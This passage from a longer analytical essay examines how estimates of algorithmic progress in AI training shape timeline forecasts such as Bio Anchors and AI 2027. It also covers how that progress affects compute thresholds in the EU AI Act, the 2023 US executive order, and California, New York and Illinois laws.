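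In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Ehud Reiter defends the same study but agrees that comparisons between old models soon lose their value. Participants acted out medical scenarios and then tried to identify a relevant condition. They succeeded 42% to 54% of the time with GPT-4o and 34% to 40% with Command R+. Reiter points out that readers can't infer from GPT-4o's lead whether the current OpenAI model is better than Cohere's newest one. He adds that a prompt wording that worked slightly better with GPT-4o may not help its successors.

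Reiter finds the best score in the whole group more useful, because it shows how close a problem was to being solved. People who could use a search engine but not a chatbot succeeded 55% to 67% of the time, more often than users of any of the three models. Newer models may well do better, but Reiter argues that anyone who claims this needs evidence from an equally careful experiment.

Reiter puts the most weight on failures that several models share. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the full scenario than when participants described it in their own words. They had enough medical knowledge but did not get the information they needed from the participants. A shared weakness is less likely to be a quirk of one model, and it gives later researchers something specific to look for.

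However, models from the same period have similar designs and training data, so they can share a weakness that the next generation lacks. A newer model might, for example, ask better questions before giving advice. Reiter says only that a common failure "may indicate" a fundamental limit. Checking whether newer models still fail would take another trial with real participants, because Reiter notes that the simulated users the Oxford researchers also tried were not a reliable substitute. Such a trial takes much longer to repeat than a benchmark, so its results will probably stay in use long after the tested models have been replaced.

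## What the rate does to forecasts of AI capabilities

Forecasters compound the rate of progress over every year until the predicted event, so an out-of-date rate causes more error in a forecast than an out-of-date test result, which misdescribes one model.

Forecasts based on compute start with a guess at how much compute a capability would take with today's methods. Better methods lower that requirement each year, while cheaper chips and higher spending raise the amount of compute that developers can afford. The capability arrives when the two amounts meet:

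years until arrival = log(R/C) / log(g × c)

R is the compute needed to reach a capability with the starting year's methods, and C is the compute of the largest run developers can afford that year. If methods improve by a factor of g each year and affordable compute grows by a factor of c, effective compute grows by a factor of g × c. For example, if R is a million times C and affordable compute grows fourfold a year, developers can reach the capability in about ten years without better methods, or in six if methods also improve 2.5-fold a year.

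### The Bio Anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used this structure in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

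Nobody knows R for such a system. Cotra made six estimates of it by comparison with the human brain, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises them. The lifetime anchor counts the brain's computation from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. The other four start from the brain's processing speed and estimate how much data a model of that speed would need. Three of these assume different "horizon lengths", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. The fourth, the genome anchor, assumes long horizons and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

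| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time (years) | Largest possible saving from methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 | 100× |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 15% | 3 | 100× |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 20% | 2 | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 | 100,000× |

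Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of her probability to every anchor being far too low. Her halving time is usually quoted as two to three years, which is roughly right, but the report gave no single figure. It also limited how far improved methods could reduce the compute required under each anchor.

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending to rise fast until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result every 2.5 years, then after 2025 effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year, which is 2.5-fold annual growth. The resulting median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and the probability of it arriving before 2030 was about 8%.

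### A halving time taken from image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on progress in methods than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found a halving time of 16 months. That study also cited a 13-month halving time for commercial optimization software between 1996 and 2017. An older survey of six fields, as a colleague described it to her, was consistent with halving times from 13 to 36 months.

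She then lengthened these times for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score, but nobody can yet measure progress toward a transformative model that way. Such a model might also need advances in several skills at once. Both reasons are sensible, but she told readers that they might want to shorten the times instead. The same study's six-month halving time for translation gave some support for that.

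*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, another forecast from the period, used the 16-month figure without adjustment and projected a gain of about 160-fold by the end of the decade. Its author later added a note expressing less confidence in algorithmic progress. Even unadjusted, the 16-month figure implies much slower progress than the roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models.

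| Halving time | Gain over 5 years | Gain over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 4× | 16× |
| 16 months | 13× | 181× |
| 8 months | 181× | 33,000× |

If the true halving time is eight months, a forecaster who assumed 30 months in 2020 would overstate the compute required in 2025 by a factor of 45. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about four years to make up that factor. At 3.6-fold it takes three years, and at 10.7-fold just over a year and a half. These figures cover only the error in the 2025 level. If the forecaster also uses the slow rate for later years, the error keeps growing.

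### The 2022 revision left the rate alone

In 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she changed which system she thought would be enough. She had been picturing one that could do nearly any job a person can do remotely, but now thought one that could automate most of AI research would count, because the rest would soon follow. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from a change in what she was forecasting.

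She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that correction equals about two and a half years of growth. She wanted to replace the fixed trend for methods with a model in which progress depends on research spending, but her list of changes didn't include a new halving time. One reader asked whether she still assumed a halving time of 2.5 years, having heard that newer data suggested about one year.

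Cotra counted the Chinchilla result as a reason for longer timelines, although it reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. Following Kaplan and colleagues, she had assumed that a model with N parameters needs training data in proportion to N^0.8, whereas the Chinchilla rule makes data proportional to N. For a model a thousand times larger than the one at which the two rules agree, the newer rule requires four times as much data and therefore four times as much compute. Her forecast held the number of parameters near the size of the brain. If it had held the loss fixed instead, the same finding would have brought the date closer. A reader objected that a better rule could hardly delay anything, because developers could keep using the old one.

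### Scott Alexander's review

By February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander considered a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he attributes most of the error to the rate of progress in methods. He relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's 2023 update to the model, which allowed for AI that speeds up AI research and had a median date of 2043.

Using Epoch AI's data, Crox found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Methods had improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices but had not accounted for training runs getting longer. With the new inputs, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

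The review speaks of a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, which makes the sources of error easy to compare. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 shows that the forecasters expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, whereas Crox's figure is 3.6-fold. (That this equals their forecast for effective compute is a coincidence.)

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
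|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends after 2025 | 2.5× | 31 | 2051 |
| Forecast rate, according to Alexander | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Forecast rate, physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Forecast rate, methods corrected | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander claims that correcting the rate for methods alone would have brought the forecast very close to current opinion, and the simple calculation supports this. But that calculation leaves out Cotra's ceilings on improvement in methods. Under the medium-horizon anchor, better methods could reduce the compute needed by at most a factor of 1,000. They would reach that limit around 2040 at her rate, but in 2026 if they improved threefold a year. After that only physical compute would grow, and the date in the last row would slip from 2032 to 2036 unless the ceiling were raised along with the rate.

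The size of the mistake also depends on which estimate of the rate is right. Cotra's 1.3 was only slightly below the 1.6-fold yearly gain in the small runs of the 2026 retraining experiment.

Neither date has been tested. Alexander says that 2030 matches current expectations, but those expectations are also forecasts, often with similar inputs. Observers can already compare the assumed growth in compute with evidence and, less reliably, the assumed improvement in methods.

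Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had earlier criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the efficiency trend. Using a range for the halving time would have widened the forecast and probably shown how much it depended on one study of image classifiers.

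### Objections to the review

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the Bio Anchors forecast was flawed before anyone chose a rate. Averaging several estimates removes errors only if each estimate has some connection to the truth. In a calculation with five inputs, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. If one input is meaningless, estimating the others carefully won't make the answer reliable. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, whose total comes mostly from the nervous systems of nematode worms. Removing the extreme anchors hardly changes the median because they cancel out, as Alexander had answered, but this doesn't show that the anchors in the middle are sound.

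*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a milder criticism along these lines, doubting that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. The combined estimate of R spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and the growth rate determines how many years that span covers. Growing by 20 orders of magnitude takes 51 years at 2.5-fold growth a year and 19 years at 10.7-fold. An error in R therefore shifts the forecast by fewer years when growth is fast, which may be part of the reason the corrected model looks so reasonable.

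David Schneider-Joseph raised a subtler problem, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated machine learning's disadvantage relative to the brain at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, plus or minus one. She based this partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have produced about the same estimate in 2000 or 2040, so they can't show how good the methods of 2020 were. But the model includes improvements only from 2020 onward. If the estimate described the methods of 2010, the forecast would leave out ten years of gains, which at threefold a year is a factor of 59,000.

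The *Contra* essay also disputes Alexander's view that progress has followed the expected path. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from reasoning for longer when used, which forecasts based on training compute leave out. One commenter replied that this was a cheap one-time gain, since very long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. If so, some capabilities arrive earlier than forecast, but the long-run rate of progress doesn't change.

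Some critics suspect social pressure would have kept the date near 2050 whatever the rate, because Cotra could have adjusted other inputs. Alexander doubts this because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only usable one at the time. Still, Cotra's model can give very different dates depending on the inputs chosen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, recalls entering values he found more plausible in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030.

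### What happens when compute stops growing

Replacing a slow rate with a fast one carries the opposite risk. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, still compared growing effective compute with a requirement, but replaced the biological anchors with its authors' own estimates. It also used time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. One of its authors gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, even without counting any help from AI in research. Extrapolations like these assume that recent gains will continue, but some of those gains may have depended on rapidly growing compute.

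An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight coauthors, contrasts two models of that dependence. Let A be the efficiency of methods, T the training compute and C the resulting capability. The usual model is

C = A × T

Here better methods raise capability by the same proportion whatever the compute. The alternative is a deliberately extreme case in which methods help only if there is enough compute to use them:

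C = min(A, T) × T

| Methods, A | Compute, T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two models give the same results in the first two rows. In the third row, researchers have improved methods tenfold again, but under the alternative model this improvement doesn't help until compute catches up in the fourth row.

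Suppose methods keep improving threefold a year while growth in compute slows from 3.6-fold to 1.3-fold a year. Under the usual model, growth in capability, measured in these units, falls from 10.8-fold to 3.9-fold a year, and the next tenfold gain takes 1.7 years. Under the alternative, once methods have outpaced compute, capability grows with the square of compute. Its growth falls from 13-fold to 1.7-fold a year, and the next tenfold gain takes 4.4 years.

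The truth probably lies between the two. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for transformers and LSTMs implies that if compute grew twofold a year instead of 4.2-fold, the transformer's advantage would grow by 27% a year instead of 63%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also gives a reason to expect less of a slowdown. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, as university groups already do.

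Growth in compute could plausibly slow. The paper lists limits on power and capital, and cites at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

### Can AI speed up its own progress?

Cunningham and his coauthors mainly ask whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour or compute. Better AI makes research more productive, research improves methods, and better methods produce better AI. The loop sustains an acceleration if

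return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from methods > 1

They estimate the return to research as ln 3/ln 3, or 1, because methods improved about threefold a year while research effort grew at about the same rate. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 for each factor of e). The condition then holds only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

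For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of the threshold. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But the authors think the effect of each point is increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

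The threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement in methods. If research effort still grows threefold, Ho's tenfold estimate for all of training would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the central estimate of 9%, while a 1.6-fold rate would raise it to 36%. Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The loop is plausibly too weak, but some rates within the available range would reverse that conclusion.

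The loop can also stall after early gains. Suppose two steps of a training process each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them a hundredfold. The whole process becomes less than twice as efficient, because the other step still uses as much compute as before. METR saw diminishing returns of another kind when it had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while money spent on human contributors kept producing gains. If the extreme model in the appendix is right, better methods add nothing once they have outrun compute, so the loop has no effect until compute grows.

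### Forecasts made with recent data

A forecaster with fresh data can still be wrong about whether progress will speed up or slow down. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a change of forecast made during 2026. The earlier forecast was that progress that year, measured by effective compute or the ECI, would be a bit slower than in 2025. The revised forecast, made after seeing how well models handled very large software tasks whose results are easy to check, was that it would be considerably faster.

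In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. If growth stayed that fast, the time remaining in a compute-based forecast would fall to a third, so the forecast's range should include this possibility even if its chance is small.

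### Using the rate in a forecast

The rate at which training methods improve is too uncertain for a long forecast to use a single number. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a capability that needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than in 2020 arrives in 2036 if methods improve 1.6-fold a year, in 2032 if they improve threefold, and in 2028 if they improve tenfold. This uncertainty matters little for a short forecast. For a capability that needs only ten times the current effective compute, the slowest and fastest of these rates give dates about eight months apart.

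Forecasters should also name the method they measure the gain against. If they estimate R for a modern transformer, they can't divide it by gains over an LSTM, because the estimate already includes the transformer's advantage.

Forecasters should also date every input. The threefold rate in the feedback calculation comes from models published up to 2023, while the productivity reports date from 2026. An estimate of R should include the year of the methods it assumes, and Schneider-Joseph found that most of Cotra's comparisons omitted it.

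A forecaster who tests what happens if spending slows should assume smaller gains from methods as well as slower growth in compute. How much smaller is uncertain, but leaving the gains unchanged means assuming that they don't depend on scale.

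## What the rate does to laws and policy

Lawmakers may need years to change an out-of-date number in a statute, far longer than a forecaster needs to update a rate. Several laws on advanced AI set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. Better training methods let developers build more capable models without reaching the threshold, while growing budgets lead more developers to exceed it.

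### Where the thresholds are

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Under guidelines from July 2025, a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data.

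The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The explanatory passage behind this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the figure an "initial threshold".

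In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed another order, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

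Three states adopted the figure of 10^26, so it remained in use after the order ended. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires every developer above the threshold to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses the same two thresholds, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

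| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | In effect | Revenue test for heavier duties | Review of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | August 2025 | None | By the Commission, when necessary |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequences | October 2023 to January 2025 | None | By the Secretary of Commerce, regularly |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | $500 million | Yearly advice from January 2027 |
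| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | $500 million | Yearly report from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | January 2027; main duties 2028 | $500 million | Yearly report from January 2029 |

### Cheaper capabilities below the threshold

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If a capability took C FLOP to train at that date and methods improve by a factor of g a year, then after t years it takes

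C / g^t

The table shows how much compute a capability that took exactly 10^25 FLOP would need three years later, in December 2026. The last column shows how long it takes before a developer can match a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, while staying below the threshold.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed in December 2026 | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
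| 2.1× | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 37 months |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 25 months |
| 16× | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 10 months |

The lowest rate comes from Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, which excludes gains from better data, and the highest is Scher's median for catching up with existing models. The catch-up rate is closer to what a regulator needs to know, because a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when a developer copies it using little compute. But Scher's rate is based on scores on general benchmarks and may not apply to a capability such as helping someone make a weapon.

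Two models from 2024 show the problem without relying on an assumed rate of improvement. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the compute set as the EU threshold and DeepSeek-V3 with only a third of it, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on MMLU and in mathematics. A regulator who looked only at compute would have examined Meta's model and ignored DeepSeek's. The Commission's power to classify individual models is meant for such cases, but the Commission can use it only after someone notices the model.

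### More models above it

Growing budgets and cheaper chips have the opposite effect. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found only one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25 FLOP, though outside estimates put a few others, including GPT-4, above that level. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Two years later, a handful of models exceeded 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It cites analysts' projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so the number would nearly double each year between those dates.

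Poorer developers will also cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming a low rental price for chips. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost less than $10 million in 2030. A threshold that applied only to the richest companies in 2024 would then apply to many start-ups, and regulators would have far more reports to check.

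### Two aims that need different thresholds

If a law uses a compute threshold to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, because as compute requirements fall, new models with that capability can stay below it. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers would have to be raised instead, because other developers will eventually exceed it as compute grows.

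The two ways of adjusting a compute threshold soon give very different numbers. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and frontier training compute grows fivefold, as Epoch AI estimates. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP set in December 2023 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 by December 2026 to cover the same capability, or rise to 1.25 × 10^27 to follow the frontier. Leaving it unchanged would achieve neither aim, and the higher figure is more than 3,000 times the lower one.

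The EU AI Act can support either moving its compute threshold with the frontier or lowering it as methods improve. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the Commission would have to move the threshold with the frontier. But Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower a threshold meant to cover a fixed capability, but they are not in themselves a reason to move one that follows the frontier, because the leading developers use them too.

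SB 53 has a clearer aim. The California Legislature wanted it to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies" behind it. The Legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation. Lawmakers therefore knew that falling compute requirements would weaken the threshold, and they left the problem to a later law. That choice is reasonable if someone notices the risk early enough for lawmakers to pass one.

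### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute thresholds to decide which models deserve a closer look, and should choose most safety measures only after testing those models. Compute is practical for this first step because a developer can estimate it cheaply before training starts, and a cloud provider can check how many chips a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A high threshold also spares most small companies, because large amounts of compute are expensive.

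Other regulators already use rough filters this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Compute is only an indirect measure of risk for regulators. More compute usually lowers the loss, a lower loss usually means greater capability, and greater capability usually means more risk. Each link has exceptions, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy". Harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that the less precisely a measure tracks risk, the lighter the duties attached to it should be.

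The relationship may be even weaker for specialised models. Biological design tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their capabilities depend much more on the quality of their data. Heim and Koessler therefore doubted whether a compute threshold made sense for these tools. A threshold low enough to cover them would apply to very many developers.

### The case against

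In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that she identified real difficulties, but they think she misrepresented the existing rules and overlooked how useful a threshold can be as a first filter. Their answer is convincing for a harmless model above the threshold, because the mistake costs the developer some money for tests and reports, and under EU law the developer can ask for release from the extra duties. Their answer is weaker for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the model doesn't trigger the more careful tests that were supposed to correct the filter's mistakes.

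Heim and Koessler also expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, which would give regulators time to adapt. A threefold yearly improvement can happen without sudden jumps, but it compounds to a factor of 27 in three years, which is more than the tenfold difference between the EU and American thresholds.

Some of their other assumptions have become outdated. They expected post-training to improve models gradually, not to let them skip generations of growth in compute, and suggested that regulators add a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements. A year later, Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning models had gained about that much over their predecessors. If that estimate is right, a single development used up the whole margin, though only part of the gain came from training.

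### What counts as training compute

A threshold also depends on which operations a developer has to count. The three state laws count pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major modifications. The explanatory text of the EU Act adds the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. At the time, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and other companies often fine-tuned the same model many times, so counting it would have required a lot of paperwork and barely changed the total.

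That advice looks worse now that developers rely more on post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If a law counted only pretraining, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving more of the training to later stages. The broader state definition prevents this but requires developers to keep better records.

Distillation is harder to regulate, because a distilled model can be capable despite a small training run. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act no longer covers them. This change matters most when the distilled model and the larger model it was trained from come from different companies. If one company made both, regulators at least have reports on the larger model.

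### Leaders, followers and time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues describe a performance effect, in which better methods help the leading developers too. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first in models from the largest spenders. This is a reason to watch those developers even if others later catch up for much less money, because governments can learn about new capabilities and prepare before they spread.

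The time they have depends on how fast followers improve. If a leader uses k times as much compute as a follower, the follower reaches the leader's current level after

log(k) / log(g × c) years

where g is the yearly improvement in methods and c the yearly growth in the follower's own compute. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute and methods improve threefold a year. A follower with a constant budget needs about 25 months. If its compute also grows fivefold a year, it needs only about 10. Distillation could shorten either period. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, as the experiments on LSTMs and transformers suggest, small developers would need longer.

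On this view, a compute threshold serves as an early warning, and falling compute requirements weaken it less. The regulator doesn't need to catch every later model with a capability if it examined the first one and used the time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But this works only if the threshold stays close to the frontier and governments act on the warning. EU and state laws place the duties on developers, so defences against widely available models would have to come from other policies.

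### Would a limit on compute slow new methods?

Some proposals go further than reporting and would cap the compute that developers may use. A cap would stop training runs from growing, but models would keep improving under it if researchers could still find better methods through small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each one had taken to develop. Even a strict cap, set at the compute used to train GPT-2 or at eight H100 chips, would have allowed about half of them. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

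The NanoGPT contest supports him, since Muon came out of experiments on exactly eight H100 chips.

However, counting innovations gives a minor improvement to normalization the same weight as the transformer, whose advantage seems to grow with the size of the run. Under a cap, researchers might still invent methods like the transformer but benefit much less from them. They might also overlook the value of these methods, as Sanderson and colleagues' small-scale tests of attention methods suggest. Half of the innovations could therefore account for much less than half of the gain.

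The historical record may also exaggerate the effect of a cap. Researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to conserve it, and some could probably have reached the same results with less. Because these biases work in opposite directions, Barnett's count is a poor guide to how much a cap would slow new methods, though it is good evidence that a cap would not stop them.

### Revenue and other tests

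Illinois's revenue test applies only to developers that already exceed 10^26 FLOP, so it isn't an alternative to a compute threshold, though it is sometimes presented as one. It mainly protects small companies. A start-up that crosses the threshold in 2030 with a $10 million run will have to publish transparency reports and disclose incidents, but it won't need a full risk framework or a yearly audit. The test does nothing about capable models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even if their developer earns billions.

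New York originally classed a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Heim and Koessler estimate that two runs of 10^26 FLOP would have been enough to exceed that limit in 2024. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Revenue is easier to check because companies already keep accounts, but the amended law is more lenient toward well-funded laboratories that train expensive models while they still have little revenue.

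Other measures track risk more closely than compute does but are harder to use early on. Regulators can test a model's dangerous capabilities only once it exists and count its users only after release. Heim and Koessler suggest combining these measures with compute, using capability tests to help identify the most advanced models and user numbers to help identify the most widely used ones.

A law could also set its threshold in effective compute, which accounts for better training methods, but it is difficult to choose the rate of improvement. Relative to the methods of December 2023, a run of 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP if methods improved 2.1-fold a year, and 4 × 10^28 FLOP if they improved 16-fold a year. A developer and a regulator could each cite a published estimate in court to support their side.

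### Five years of the EU Act

The largest problem in the EU Act's history was that the original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and choosing a better number would not have solved it. When the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, these models were not yet widely used, and the proposal classified AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, such as hiring or education. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models before they reached agreement.

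The table shows how many times compute requirements halved between the proposal and later stages, using Ho and colleagues' estimate of one halving every eight months. The last column shows the total reduction at the slower rate of 2.1-fold a year.

| Stage | Months since the proposal | Halvings | Total reduction | Reduction at 2.1× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 19 | 2.4 | 5× | 3× |
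| Political agreement, December 2023 | 32 | 4 | 16× | 7× |
| Act in force, August 2024 | 40 | 5 | 32× | 12× |
| Duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 52 | 6.5 | 91× | 25× |
| Original date for most high-risk duties, August 2026 | 64 | 8 | 256× | 52× |

In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. At a rate of one halving every eight months, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves one and a half times during each year of delay.

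The number of halvings is a poor measure of how out of date each part of the law is. The duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system does, so a fall in training compute doesn't change which systems they cover. A program that ranks job applicants unfairly is a problem whether it took 10^20 or 10^26 FLOP to train. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that most rules on AI should not depend on compute. The 2021 proposal went out of date because a new kind of product with no single intended use appeared. A formula that lowered a compute threshold every year would not have helped, since the proposal contained none.

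### Reviews and their costs

The most common remedy is to require regular reviews. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The California Legislature requires the department to consider, among other things, that developers should be able to work out before training whether the law will apply to them, and that outsiders should be able to check. These conditions favour keeping some kind of compute threshold, because few other measures meet them.

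Yearly reviews would be frequent enough if lawmakers acted on them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold meant to track that capability would be off by at most a factor of three just before each correction. But the three states' threshold dates from October 2023, and their first reviews come late. At threefold a year, the compute needed will have fallen about 30-fold by California's first review, 100-fold by New York's and 300-fold by Illinois's. The reviews produce only recommendations, so each legislature still has to pass an amendment. The Commission can act faster because it can change the EU threshold itself.

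Frequent changes to a threshold make planning harder for developers, who schedule large runs and set their budgets months in advance. If the threshold moves during that time, a company may have to prepare security measures and evaluations it had not expected. Each review also gives companies a chance to lobby for a weaker rule. Lawmakers could avoid these reviews by writing an automatic yearly adjustment into the law, but they would have to choose a rate. If they lowered the threshold threefold a year and methods really improved 2.1-fold, the threshold would be about six times too low after five years.

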